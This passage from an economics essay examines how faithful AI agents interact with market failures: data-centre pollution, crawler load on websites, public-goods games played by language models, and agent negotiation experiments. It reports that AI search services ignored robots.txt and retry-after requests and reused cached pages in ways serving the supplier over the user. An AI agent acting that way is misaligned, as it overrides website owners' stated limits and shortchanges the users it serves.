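The total depends on Muller's assumptions. It falls to $9.9 billion if carbon dioxide does damage of only $50 a tonne, and rises to $33.6 billion if data centres run at 75 per cent of capacity. By using average emissions, Muller also assumes that data centres draw on the same mix of power stations as everybody else, but the plants that start up to meet new demand may be dirtier or cleaner. The working paper has not been peer reviewed. Muller provisionally attributes only 15 per cent of the damage, or $3.7 billion, to AI and about a quarter to cryptocurrency mining.

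The $24.6 billion is total harm, like the 800 in the worked example, and the deadweight loss is probably much smaller. Suppose a charge of $100 per megawatt-hour would make data centres use 10 per cent less electricity, or about 25 million megawatt-hours. With straight-line demand and flat supply, the deadweight loss is half of $100 times 25 million, or $1.25 billion. If the charge would cut use by 30 per cent, the loss is about $3.8 billion. Nobody seems to know which response is more realistic.

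Muller also compares AI's share of the damage with its possible benefits. If AI raises GDP by 0.5 per cent, the damage is only 2.4 per cent of the gain. This is a good argument against switching the data centres off, but an activity whose benefits far exceed its damage can still be too large or pollute too much.

Gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, illustrate the second problem. They power SpaceXAI's data centre Colossus 2. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellite readings to compare nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometres of the turbines with levels 10 to 20 kilometres away. From April to July 2026, the difference was larger than before, by about half the area's previous nitrogen dioxide level. This was the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations in the United States. The increase spread downwind and grew as more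 turbines arrived, which makes causes other than the turbines unlikely.

Qiang and colleagues calculate from estimated emissions that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, with damage of $49 million. About 82 per cent of the deaths occur outside Mississippi, the state that authorized the turbines. The death toll comes from a model rather than from satellite measurements. It rises to 8.5 with a newer estimate of how fine particles affect mortality, and it leaves out the effects of ozone.

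Equipment that converts nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water would prevent most of these deaths. On a new turbine used for 30 years, it would prevent damage worth about 1.5 to 1.6 times its cost. But Mississippi authorized most of the turbines for about a year, and over a single year the prevented damage is worth about 0.18 times the cost. A state that counted only deaths within its borders would reject the equipment even over 30 years.

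People chose these turbines, but a faithful planning agent would have had the same incentives. Unless a rule required the equipment, the agent's operator would pay the whole cost while most of the benefit went to people in other states. Connecting the site to the grid instead might not help much. Qiang and colleagues find that the turbines do about as much damage per unit of electricity as the grid does when soot and sulphur dioxide are included.

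### The load on websites

AI agents impose costs on websites more directly. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put test pages on their own servers, asked AI search services questions about those pages and recorded every request the servers received. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services typically requested a page once per question, while xAI's requested it six times. The extra requests may help the user get an answer, but the website bears the cost of serving them.

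A busy server can send a response specifying how long a visitor should wait before trying again. When the test servers specified ten seconds, no service waited and then retried. In one test, OpenAI's service retried too soon, Anthropic's gave up, and xAI's sent its usual batch of overlapping requests. OpenAI's and xAI's services also ignored robots.txt, a file specifying what automated visitors may read on a website.

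Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI often reuse a page fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question. This reduces the load on the website and saves the AI company money, but the user may get information that is a day or more out of date. The practice therefore seems to serve the agent's supplier better than its user.

The study doesn't put a money value on the load, but Wikipedia's experience gives some idea of how it can grow. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that traffic from image and video downloads had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, and attributes most of the growth to programs collecting material to train AI models rather than to agents answering a user's question.

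Wikimedia stores popular pages in data centres close to readers, which makes those pages cheap to serve. Bots also read obscure pages, which cost more to serve because they have to come from a central data centre. As a result, bots account for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic.

An extra download also does more harm on a busy network than on a quiet one. This resembles the example in which cheaper production raised the loss from 80 to 125. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a video of his 1980 presidential debate, and some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour. Mueller and colleagues say the network should have coped, but that bots had already used up much of its spare capacity. Smaller sites have less capacity to spare. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes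 a non-profit group's water-quality site where bots made up an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of the traffic and slowed the server for human visitors.

Some of Wikimedia's costs may be avoidable. In a reply to the article, a Wikipedia contributor said that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its images for more than a decade, so anyone who wanted them all had to fetch them one by one. Mueller answered that bots also copy text that Wikimedia does offer in bulk, because their owners want one tool that works on every site. Both explanations could be partly right.

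According to *terms.txt* (2026), websites tolerated search engines' crawlers because the search engines sent them visitors, about one for every five pages read. In one week of June 2025, Anthropic's crawlers read about 70,900 pages for each visitor the company sent. Money may make up for some of the lost visitors, since *Mining the commons* reports that Wikimedia now has paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others.

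### Research that benefits outsiders

Externalities can also be beneficial. Korinek and Balwit mention tools for scientific discovery, which may be worth far more to society than to their developers. The same formula applies, but the market makes too little. If each unit in the original example gave outsiders a benefit of 20 instead of a harm, the market would still make 40 units, but the efficient output would be 50. The loss would again be 100, and a cost reduction of 20 would not change it.

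Suppose a project costs 10 and would earn a firm 8 and benefit others by 15. The firm's faithful agent turns it down, and society loses a net benefit of 13. If AI lowers the cost to 7, the agent accepts the project, which removes this loss. But another project, worth 5 to the firm and 4 to others, was not worth doing at a cost of 10 and is worth doing at 7. The agent still turns it down, which creates a new loss of 2. If the curves are straight lines and the outside benefit is constant, the losses that disappear and the new ones cancel out.

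Firms can also do too much research when they compete for the same discovery. Suppose the first firm to develop a drug will earn 100 from its patent, and every firm that enters the race has an equal chance of winning. If entering costs 30, a third firm expects to earn 33 and joins, but a fourth would expect only 25 and stay out. The three firms spend 90 in total. If one firm would have developed the drug just as soon, 60 of that is waste. Suppose research agents then reduce the cost of entering to 10. Nine firms can enter at a profit, so they again spend 90 in total, but 80 of it is now waste.

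## Who pays for goods that everyone can use?

The firework display in the earlier example came in one size, so the four households only had to decide whether to have it. But most public goods can be larger or smaller, so somebody also has to decide how much to provide. A town can build a higher flood barrier, for example, and a free software project can fix more bugs.

Paul Samuelson published the standard rule in 1954. A public good should grow until the benefit of one more unit, added up over everyone who uses it, equals the cost of that unit:

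$$\sum_i MB_i = MC.$$

Samuelson traced the theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. According to *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, the rule for private goods is a special case. Nobody else benefits from the bread you eat, so the sum contains only your own benefit, which you already compare with the price. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, adds that the taxes paying for the good must not distort people's choices, since a tax that discourages work causes a further loss.

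Suppose the four households can buy fireworks by the minute. Each values the first minute at 9, the second at 8, and so on down to 1 for the ninth. If a minute costs 8, one household will buy two minutes. Nobody will pay for a third because it is worth only 7 to each household, although it is worth 28 to all four together. Under Samuelson's rule the display should last eight minutes, because the eighth is worth 2 to each household, or 8 in total, which equals its cost. Faithful agents buy only two minutes, so the households forgo a surplus of 60.

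AI may make such goods cheaper to provide. What happens to the loss depends on how far the cost falls:

| Cost per minute | Minutes bought | Efficient minutes | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 7 | 84 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 60 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

At a cost of 12, a long display is worth having but still too expensive for any household to buy alone. At a cost of 4, one household buys most of it for its own enjoyment, and the others watch for free. The failure therefore grows at first as production gets cheaper, then shrinks.

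### Why a faithful agent gives nothing

Suppose that 100 people have $10 each, and every dollar given to a shared fund returns 5 cents to each of them, including the giver. Each dollar given creates $5 of total benefit, so under Samuelson's rule everyone should give all $10. But the giver gets back only 5 cents of each dollar and loses the other 95 cents.

If all 100 agents give $10, each operator ends up with $50. If one agent keeps its operator's $10 while the other 99 give, its operator ends up with $59.50. If nobody else gives, an operator ends up with $10 if its agent keeps the money and 50 cents if it gives. Keeping the money is better by $9.50 whatever the others do, so agents serving operators who care only about their own money give nothing. Together the operators end up with $4,000 less than if all the agents had given.

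A little concern for others would change this. If an operator counts a dollar gained by someone else as worth $w$ dollars of his own, he wants his agent to give when

$$0.05 + 99 \times 0.05\,w \ge 1,$$

which means when $w$ is at least about 0.19. People do give in experiments. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites an average of 37.7 per cent of their money in games like this one. A faithful agent would continue to give if its operator gave out of kindness, but not if he gave because he misunderstood the game. If much human giving comes from misunderstanding, faithful agents will amplify the failure by correcting it.

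Experiments on delegating to agents have had mixed results. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes public-goods games in which delegation increased cooperation, apparently because people who chose a strategy in advance could not abandon it in anger partway through the game. It also cites studies in which delegation made people more selfish or more willing to cheat.

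### Experiments with language models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven copies of a language model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so with all seven agents in one group, each token contributed returned about 0.23 tokens to its giver. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

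Copies of Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average. Copies of o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4 on average, and five or fewer in 69 per cent of cases. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its payoff. But the o1-mini agents earned 39.8 tokens per round, less than the 46.8 that the Llama agents earned and slightly less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed.

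Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make models worse at cooperating. But all their reasoning models came from OpenAI, so other features of the company's training might explain the difference. They also ran two of the five reasoning set-ups only once.

Affonso's tests of 25 models suggest that cooperation depends more on a model's training than on its reasoning ability. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same conflict between private and shared gain, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's cooperation was easier to predict from its developer than from its size or reasoning ability. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over successive versions, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. An operator who upgraded a model without changing the instructions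 could therefore get a much more or less cooperative agent.

### Fidelity or habit?

Neither experiment shows whether free-riding models are faithful to their operators. The prompts in *Corrupted by Reasoning* deliberately gave the agents no goal, so they had no operator's wishes to follow. The prompts in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) told models to maximize their own payout, so a model that withheld its tokens was following instructions. A good test would change the operator's goal and check whether the agent's contributions changed too.

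*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to this situation. Six copies of a model each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, a catastrophe might destroy whatever they had kept. When the chance of catastrophe was zero, giving helped nobody, but four of the five models still gave.

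Some models give almost nothing when the prompt says that only the player's own final cash matters. With zero risk, adding this instruction to a neutral prompt reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's giving from 18.0 units to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4. Grok 4.20's giving fell only from 39.8 to 36.7.

Even the models that responded did not follow their stated goal closely. When the risk was 10 per cent, Haiku and Gemini still gave about 20 units each to avoid an expected loss of 4. A very cautious player might do the same, but only GPT-5.6 Luna gave much less at low risk than at high risk. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the selfish goal and did not test an unselfish one.

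*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) separates private from shared gain more precisely. An agent can either do its own task, worth 0.35, or look up a hidden hazard that threatens another agent. Suppose the lookup reduces the agent's payoff by 0.10 and avoiding the hazard is worth 1 to the team. The agent then gives up 0.45 by helping, so helping always benefits the team but benefits the agent only if its share of the team's gain exceeds 45 per cent.

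GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the break-even point and always helped when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3 per cent of the decisions where helping lost it money, and Fable 5 in 97.9 per cent, although both answered questions about the payoffs correctly. In their written explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent. Fable did the most good, but if the operators wanted only their own payoff, Sol served them most faithfully.

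Fable's help also varied with the setup. When both agents made their own choices, it looked up the hazard only 5.6 per cent of the time once doing so cost 0.15. Other details unrelated to an operator's goals also matter. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) found that when a suggested contribution was already filled in, small changes in the accompanying sentence could make the same model follow the suggestion or largely ignore it. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation collapsed faster with prompts in Vietnamese than in English.

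We can therefore learn little from current models about how perfectly faithful agents would behave. The theory predicts that such agents would free-ride when their operators wanted them to, and Sol's behaviour shows that a model can do this accurately.

Commercial pressure may also favour free-riders. In Huynh and colleagues' game, a player who gives less than the rest of the group always earns more than they do. The researchers simulated agents switching to whichever model earned more. In a population of six, switching favoured the model that gave least. At 90 per cent risk, groups then reached the target only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, where agents met in changing groups, switching favoured a model that gave its fair share at moderate and high risk.

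### Sharing a lake

The fish in a shared lake are not a pure public good, because every fish caught leaves one fewer for others. But if nobody can keep people away, fishing less has the same problem as giving to a fund, because one person gives something up and everyone shares the benefit.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100 tons. If each takes 10 tons a month, each ends the year with 120. If they empty the lake in the first month, as several of the weaker models did, each gets only 20. GovSim also has a shared pasture and a shared river that follow the same arithmetic. Across all three settings, the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource from collapsing all year in 53.3 per cent of runs. When a newcomer instructed to care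 only about its own profit joined, the share fell to 33.3 per cent.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to poor reasoning about long-run effects. An agent that mistakenly destroys its operator's future catch is not serving the operator faithfully. But a competent agent would still have a reason to overfish. A ton left in the lake grows to two, but if the five agents share those equally, the one that left it gets back only 0.4 tons.

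In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let newer models write fishing laws as short programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of communities that lasted the full 12 rounds without anyone starving was 52.5 per cent without laws and 75.0 per cent with them. With only 40 runs in each group, the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, the share was 0 without laws and 2.5 per cent with them.

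Enforcement may also matter more than training an agent to care about the group. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained models on rewards for collective results, then tested them in a public-goods game. The smaller model's contributions peaked partway through training, collapsed and only partly recovered. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout.

### Knowledge as a by-product

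People have often contributed to shared knowledge while solving their own problems. A programmer who ran into an error used to post it on a public question site, where the answer also helped everyone who later had the same problem. If her agent now solves it privately, she gets her answer sooner, but nobody else sees it. Suppose posting the solution would take her ten minutes and save 200 strangers five minutes each, or 1,000 minutes in total. Her agent still won't post it unless she wants to help them. Product reviews depend on the same kind of unpaid effort.

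*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow, the largest question site for programmers, with Russian and Chinese counterparts whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to the others. Users rated the remaining posts no better or worse than before, which suggests that the site did not lose only its worst questions.

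Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT, and many users complained about strict moderation. The comparison sites help rule out causes that affected all programmers' forums, but not causes specific to Stack Overflow. If AI answers questions just as well, the drop in questions becomes a loss only later, when new software appears and nobody has published solutions for people or models to learn from.

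Publishers have a related problem when AI answers replace visits to their pages, because visitors may see an advertisement, subscribe or become contributors. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to Google pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. Google tends to show summaries for particular kinds of question, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by roughly 8 per cent in a year. It blamed AI answers and young people's preference for video platforms.

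Open-source software can become more widely used while its website loses visitors. The founder of Tailwind, a free toolkit for designing web pages, said in January 2026 that it was more popular than ever, but that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80 per cent. Users discovered the company's paid products through the documentation, and AI tools can write Tailwind code for them without sending them there. But one company's account can't establish the cause, and sales might have slowed anyway because customers paid for the products only once.

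AI also makes documentation and bug fixes cheaper to produce. As with the fireworks, this could eventually lead individual users to pay for work that benefits everyone. But a fix adds nothing to shared knowledge if the user's agent never publishes it.

### A personal price for everyone

The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919 that people pay for a public good according to what it is worth to them. In the fireworks example, where the display costs 8 a minute, each household would pay 2 a minute. At that price each would want eight minutes, and together they would cover the cost. If households had different tastes, they would pay different prices, but all would want the same length of display.

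Setting these prices requires knowing what everyone wants, which used to be impractical, but faithful agents might know what their operators want. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine assistants in *Virtual Agent Economies* that understand their users' preferences and bid against one another for a holiday room. They also propose "mission economies", markets designed to direct agents' efforts towards collective goals. An agent could report how much its operator values each proposed park or software repair, and a program could calculate each person's price from these reports.

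Honestly reporting how much an operator values a park costs that operator money. If its agent understates the value, the operator can still use the park as long as others pay enough, whereas an agent that bids too low for a room may lose it to the other bidder.

Suppose a street lamp costs 48 and is worth 30 to Ana, 20 to Ben and 10 to Carla. Each person's agent reports what the lamp is worth to them, and they split the cost in proportion to the reports. If the agents report honestly, Ana pays 24, Ben 16 and Carla 8. But if Ana's agent reports 18, the total is still 48, so the lamp is still built and she pays only 18. Ben and Carla would also save money by understating. If all three agents report 60 per cent of the true value, the total is 36, nobody builds the lamp, and the three lose a surplus of 12.

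People may understate how much they value a shared good so that they pay less for it. Samuelson raised this objection in 1954, and better agents don't remove it. Private values also cause trouble between two bargainers, but understating is safer in a large group because each person's report has less effect on whether the project goes ahead. Making the agents honest wouldn't be enough, because someone like Ana, who wants a shared lamp, could tell her own agent that she hardly cared about it.

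### Making honesty pay

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a way around this in the early 1970s. In Clarke's version, each resident takes on a fixed share of the cost, here 16. The residents install the lamp if their reported values add up to at least 48. Anyone whose report changes the decision also pays an amount equal to the net loss this causes the others.

Ben would gain 4 from the lamp and Carla would lose 6, so without Ana's report they would reject it by a margin of 2. Ana's report changes the decision, so she pays that 2 on top of her 16. Reporting any other value of 18 or more wouldn't change her payment, which depends only on what Ben and Carla report. Reporting less than 18 would save her 18 but lose her a lamp worth 30. If the lamp were really worth only 17 to her, she would have to pay 18 for it if she exaggerated to get it. So her agent can do no better than tell the truth,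 whatever the others report, and the same is true of Ben's and Carla's agents.

Agents could make the mechanism much more practical by working out their operators' values for thousands of small projects. But it has costs that faithful agents don't remove:

- **The extra charge has to leave the group.** If Ben received part of Ana's 2, his agent would report 18 instead of 20 to raise her charge to 4. Throwing the money away reduces the residents' total gain from 12 to 10, and no mechanism of this kind can always avoid both problems.
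- **Some people lose.** Carla pays 16 for a lamp worth 10 to her. She wouldn't join voluntarily, so somebody needs the power to make her pay.
- **Agents can collude.** If Ben's agent reports 22, Ana's extra charge disappears and Ben still pays 16. Ana could give Ben 1 for the favour, and both would gain. Agents that find each other and strike deals cheaply would make such arrangements easier, and if enough of them exaggerated, the street could end up with lamps that cost more than they were worth.

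## Can agents bargain their way to an efficient outcome?

The ability to make deals at little cost lets agents cheat a scheme for funding street lamps, but it might also remove many externalities. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the people affected by a harm will agree on an efficient outcome, whichever side the law favours. Economists call this the Coase theorem.

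The delivery company's lorries wake a street at five in the morning. Suppose the route saves the company 30 a day and the lost sleep costs the residents 50. If the residents have a right to quiet, the company would have to pay them at least 50 to use the street, so it takes another route. If the company has a right to use the street, the residents can pay it between 30 and 50 to stay away. The lorries avoid the street in both cases, although the residents are better off in the first. If the route saved 80, the lorries would use it under either rule.

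Transaction costs make such deals rare. Moving the lorries creates a surplus of only 20. If the harm falls on 25 households, finding them, agreeing what each will pay and drawing up a contract could easily cost more than 20. If agents did this work for pennies, the deal would go ahead, reducing the market failure.

### Cheaper deals and their side effects

*The Coasean Singularity?*, a book chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues forthcoming in 2026, argues that AI agents can very cheaply do most of the work that creates transaction costs, including learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. An agent can also run many negotiations at once and start them early, for example by negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026.

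Agents could make better matching systems practical too. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method of pairing people, such as workers and employers, so that no two of them would rather have each other than the partners they got. It requires everyone to rank their options. Few people would rank thousands of jobs, but an agent could do it after a conversation about what its operator wants.

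But cheap communication can cause congestion. Suppose a job application has a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining the applicant £1,000. It is worth £1 to him on average, so he wouldn't spend an evening on it, but his agent will send it for a penny. If reading it costs the employer £5, together they lose about £4. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging fees, and mention a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets websites bill automated visitors.

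Shahidi and colleagues also expect sellers to make prices harder to compare when agents compare them more thoroughly. For example, a shop might move part of its price into fees that depend on the details of each order. Shoppers' agents would then need more computing power to work out the full price. They regard the overall effect of agents on welfare as an open empirical question.

### A price for driving down your street

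Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has a personal agent that knows their preferences in detail. The agent of a family with an asthmatic child would announce a high price for diesel lorries to enter their street, and each lorry's agent would decide whether to pay this "clean air fee" or take another route. The price would fall to zero for a neighbour in labour.

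The government would not set any of these prices, but it would still enforce contracts, assign initial rights, and ban threats such as engineered pathogens, which nobody could sensibly price. Krier also suggests vouchers so that poorer people can have agents.

He accepts that the initial assignment of rights affects the result even if bargaining is free. Suppose a poor resident could pay at most 20 for quiet but would want 60 to give it up. A company that saves 40 by using her street will use it if the company holds the right, and avoid it if she does. Both outcomes are efficient, so bargaining cannot settle which is better.

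Another problem with the clean air fee is that a faithful agent may not reveal how much the fumes harm the family. Suppose each lorry does harm of 10 and is equally likely to save anything from 0 to 50 by using the street. A price of 10 would be efficient, but it would only cover the harm. The family's agent instead chooses 30, the best price for the family. Two-fifths of the lorries pay it, and the family gains 20 from each after subtracting the harm. Another two-fifths, those that would save between 10 and 30, go round, even though using the street would save them more than it would harm the family.

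### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A better bargaining procedure could reduce this loss, but Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that none can generally remove it. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know what an item is worth to themselves, but know only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. The ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. As Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, restate the theorem, no procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

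- The two trade whenever the buyer's value is higher.
- Both take part willingly.
- Both do best by reporting their values honestly.
- Nobody outside the trade adds money.

The honesty condition is less restrictive than it looks. If traders bid dishonestly under some procedure, an equivalent honest procedure would have them report their true values to a computer that makes the same dishonest bids for them.

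To see why the conditions conflict, suppose the buyer's value $v$ and the seller's value $c$ are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the buyer and seller trade whenever $v$ exceeds $c$, the average surplus is 1/6, counting cases with no trade as zero.

Under this rule, a buyer with value $v$ trades with probability $v$, the chance that the seller's value is lower. He could pretend that his value was slightly lower, pay what such a buyer pays and trade almost as often. To keep him honest, the procedure must give him a gain that rises with his value at a rate equal to his chance of trading. His gain must therefore be at least

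$$\int_0^v x\,dx = \frac{v^2}{2},$$

which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same reasoning gives sellers an average of at least 1/6. Together the two sides need 1/3, but their trades produce only 1/6.

Giving up the least valuable trades closes this gap. If the two trade only when $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least $t$, the average surplus and the gains needed to keep both sides honest are

$$S(t) = \frac16 - \frac{t^2}{2} + \frac{t^3}{3}, \qquad R(t) = \frac{(1-t)^3}{3}.$$

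As $t$ rises from zero, the two first become equal at $t = 1/4$, where both are 9/64. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rule does better. The best feasible procedure therefore yields 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84 per cent.

In one simple procedure, each side submits a sealed price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between. Suppose values range from £0 to £100. In one equilibrium, a buyer who values a bicycle at £61 bids £49, while a seller who would accept as little as £45 asks for £55. They don't trade, so they lose a surplus of £16.

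Bargaining is free in this example and both agents are faithful. The loss occurs because each agent conceals how much the deal is worth to its operator to get a better price. People bargaining for themselves would suffer the same loss if they concealed this equally well, and a smaller one if they revealed more. An operator's scruples could also reduce the loss. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025) suggests that traders who consider what would happen if everyone behaved as they do may exploit private information less.

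The size of the loss depends on how much the buyer and seller are likely to value the item. Liu and colleagues prove that the best procedure always earns at least half the possible surplus, and that no higher guarantee holds in every case. Simpler procedures can also do fairly well. If the seller names a final price in the uniform example, the two earn 75 per cent of the possible surplus. *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade with Samples* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) shows that letting the right trader name the price guarantees some fixed fraction of the surplus, even if that trader knows the other's likely values only from a sample. Agents can also help by finding more traders, because a buyer who bids too low is then more likely to lose the item to somebody else.

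### Holdouts, unclear rights and absent parties

Bargaining becomes harder when a deal needs many people's consent. If a developer needs ten houses, each owner can hold out for most of the profit. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each owner privately enters the least they would accept. Software then uses these figures to make a single offer with a common price. He claims that overstating that minimum wouldn't raise an owner's payment.

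That cannot be true of every owner if the price depends on their reports. Suppose three owners want at least 10, 20 and 30. The common price must be 30 to satisfy them all, so the third owner can raise it by reporting 35. If the price were fixed in advance, owners would gain nothing by misreporting, but many good projects would fail. Suppose ten owners' minimums are each equally likely to lie anywhere from £0 to £100,000, and the developer can pay £600,000. The project is worth doing about 86 per cent of the time. But if the developer offers each owner £60,000, all ten accept only 0.6 per cent of the time. The Clarke–Groves charges described earlier would give owners a reason to report honestly, but only by forcing some of them to sell or by bringing in outside money.

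Krier also proposes that owners who name very high prices pay a regular fee, set as a percentage of the price they name. This would discourage exaggeration, but the rate is hard to get right. An owner who raises her price by £1 gains £1 if she sells, but pays the fee on that £1 whether or not she sells. So she does best by naming what her home is worth to her only if the fee rate equals her chance of selling. If the fee is 5 per cent and her chance of selling is 2 per cent, she will name too low a price and may have to sell her home for less than it is worth to her.

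Unclear rights can also waste money. Suppose the company and the residents go to court over who controls the street, at a cost of 10 each. The lorries will eventually go elsewhere whoever wins, but if the company wins, the residents will pay it 40 to reroute them. If each side thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the company expects to gain 32 less its costs, so it won't settle for less than 22. The residents expect to pay 8 plus their costs, so they won't offer more than 18. They can't settle, and together they waste 20 on lawyers. If their agents both put the odds at 50 per cent, any payment between 10 and 30 would suit both sides. Better forecasts would help, but agents cannot create a right that the law leaves undefined. Shahidi and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind between websites that want to keep agents out and agents that can pass for human visitors.

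Some of the people affected may have no agent to bargain for them. Most of the deaths that Qiang and colleagues attribute to Mississippi's gas turbines occur in other states, and the victims don't know that the turbines harmed them. Vouchers could buy them agents, which might trace the harm and demand payment. But nobody can ask people who haven't been born what they would accept. A trustee could bargain for them, but somebody alive today would have to choose its goals.

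### When language models negotiate

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. Each side knew only its own limit. When a deal could benefit both sides, the models reached one in 86 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model and whether it was buying or selling.

These rates don't conflict with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. The experiment used different ranges of values, and nothing shows that each model was doing the best it could for its own side. The share of deals closed is also a poor guide to the share of surplus captured. In the uniform example, the best procedure completes 56 per cent of the worthwhile trades but captures 84 per cent of the surplus, because the trades it misses are the ones with the smallest gains.

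OpenAI's o3 did best as both buyer and seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, then made large concessions, and it took 77 per cent of the surplus when it reached a deal. In some negotiations no price could suit both sides, so the right result was no deal. When GPT-4.1 was selling to o3 in these cases, it still agreed to a loss-making price 11.5 per cent of the time, which a faithful agent would never do.

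*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied 9,840 supply-contract negotiations in which only the buyer had private information about demand. Nine models reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and earned 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus, before subtracting any cost of delay. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

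The models took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in theory. Liang and Xu calculate that this delay would waste 21 to 34 per cent of the surplus, but they intend the figure as a stress test. Agents that exchange offers in seconds may lose almost none of the surplus over three rounds.

The split of the surplus depended mostly on how patient the prompts told each side to be. Operators can set this freely, so each may want an agent that seems in no hurry to settle. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could become a race to the bottom that destroys surplus. Suppose two operators are dividing 10. Two flexible agents get 5 each, a tough agent gets 8 from a flexible one, and two tough agents never agree. If neither operator sees the other's choice and both use the same strategy, then in the only equilibrium each chooses a tough agent 60 per cent of the time. Talks then fail 36 per cent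 of the time, even though both agents follow their instructions exactly.

A milder version of this conflict appeared in a large competition between AI negotiators, with 182,812 negotiations by Liang and Xu's count. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that agents with more dominant prompts earned more when they reached a deal, but created less value together with the other side.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real goods. Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The version of the market that counted produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two other versions, the company randomly gave each person either the stronger Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, while the median price was $12.

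People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 was balanced, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. The price differences are transfers from one employee to another, so they aren't evidence of waste. But Opus users completed about two more deals each, which suggests that weaker agents may miss worthwhile trades. The volunteers were colleagues trading cheap items, though, and companies with more at stake might bargain much harder.

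### Why loyalty isn't enough

Some failures remain even when agents have no private information. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the example of two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the beach road 2, but congestion reduces each car's value by 3 if both take the motorway, or by 2 if both take the beach road.

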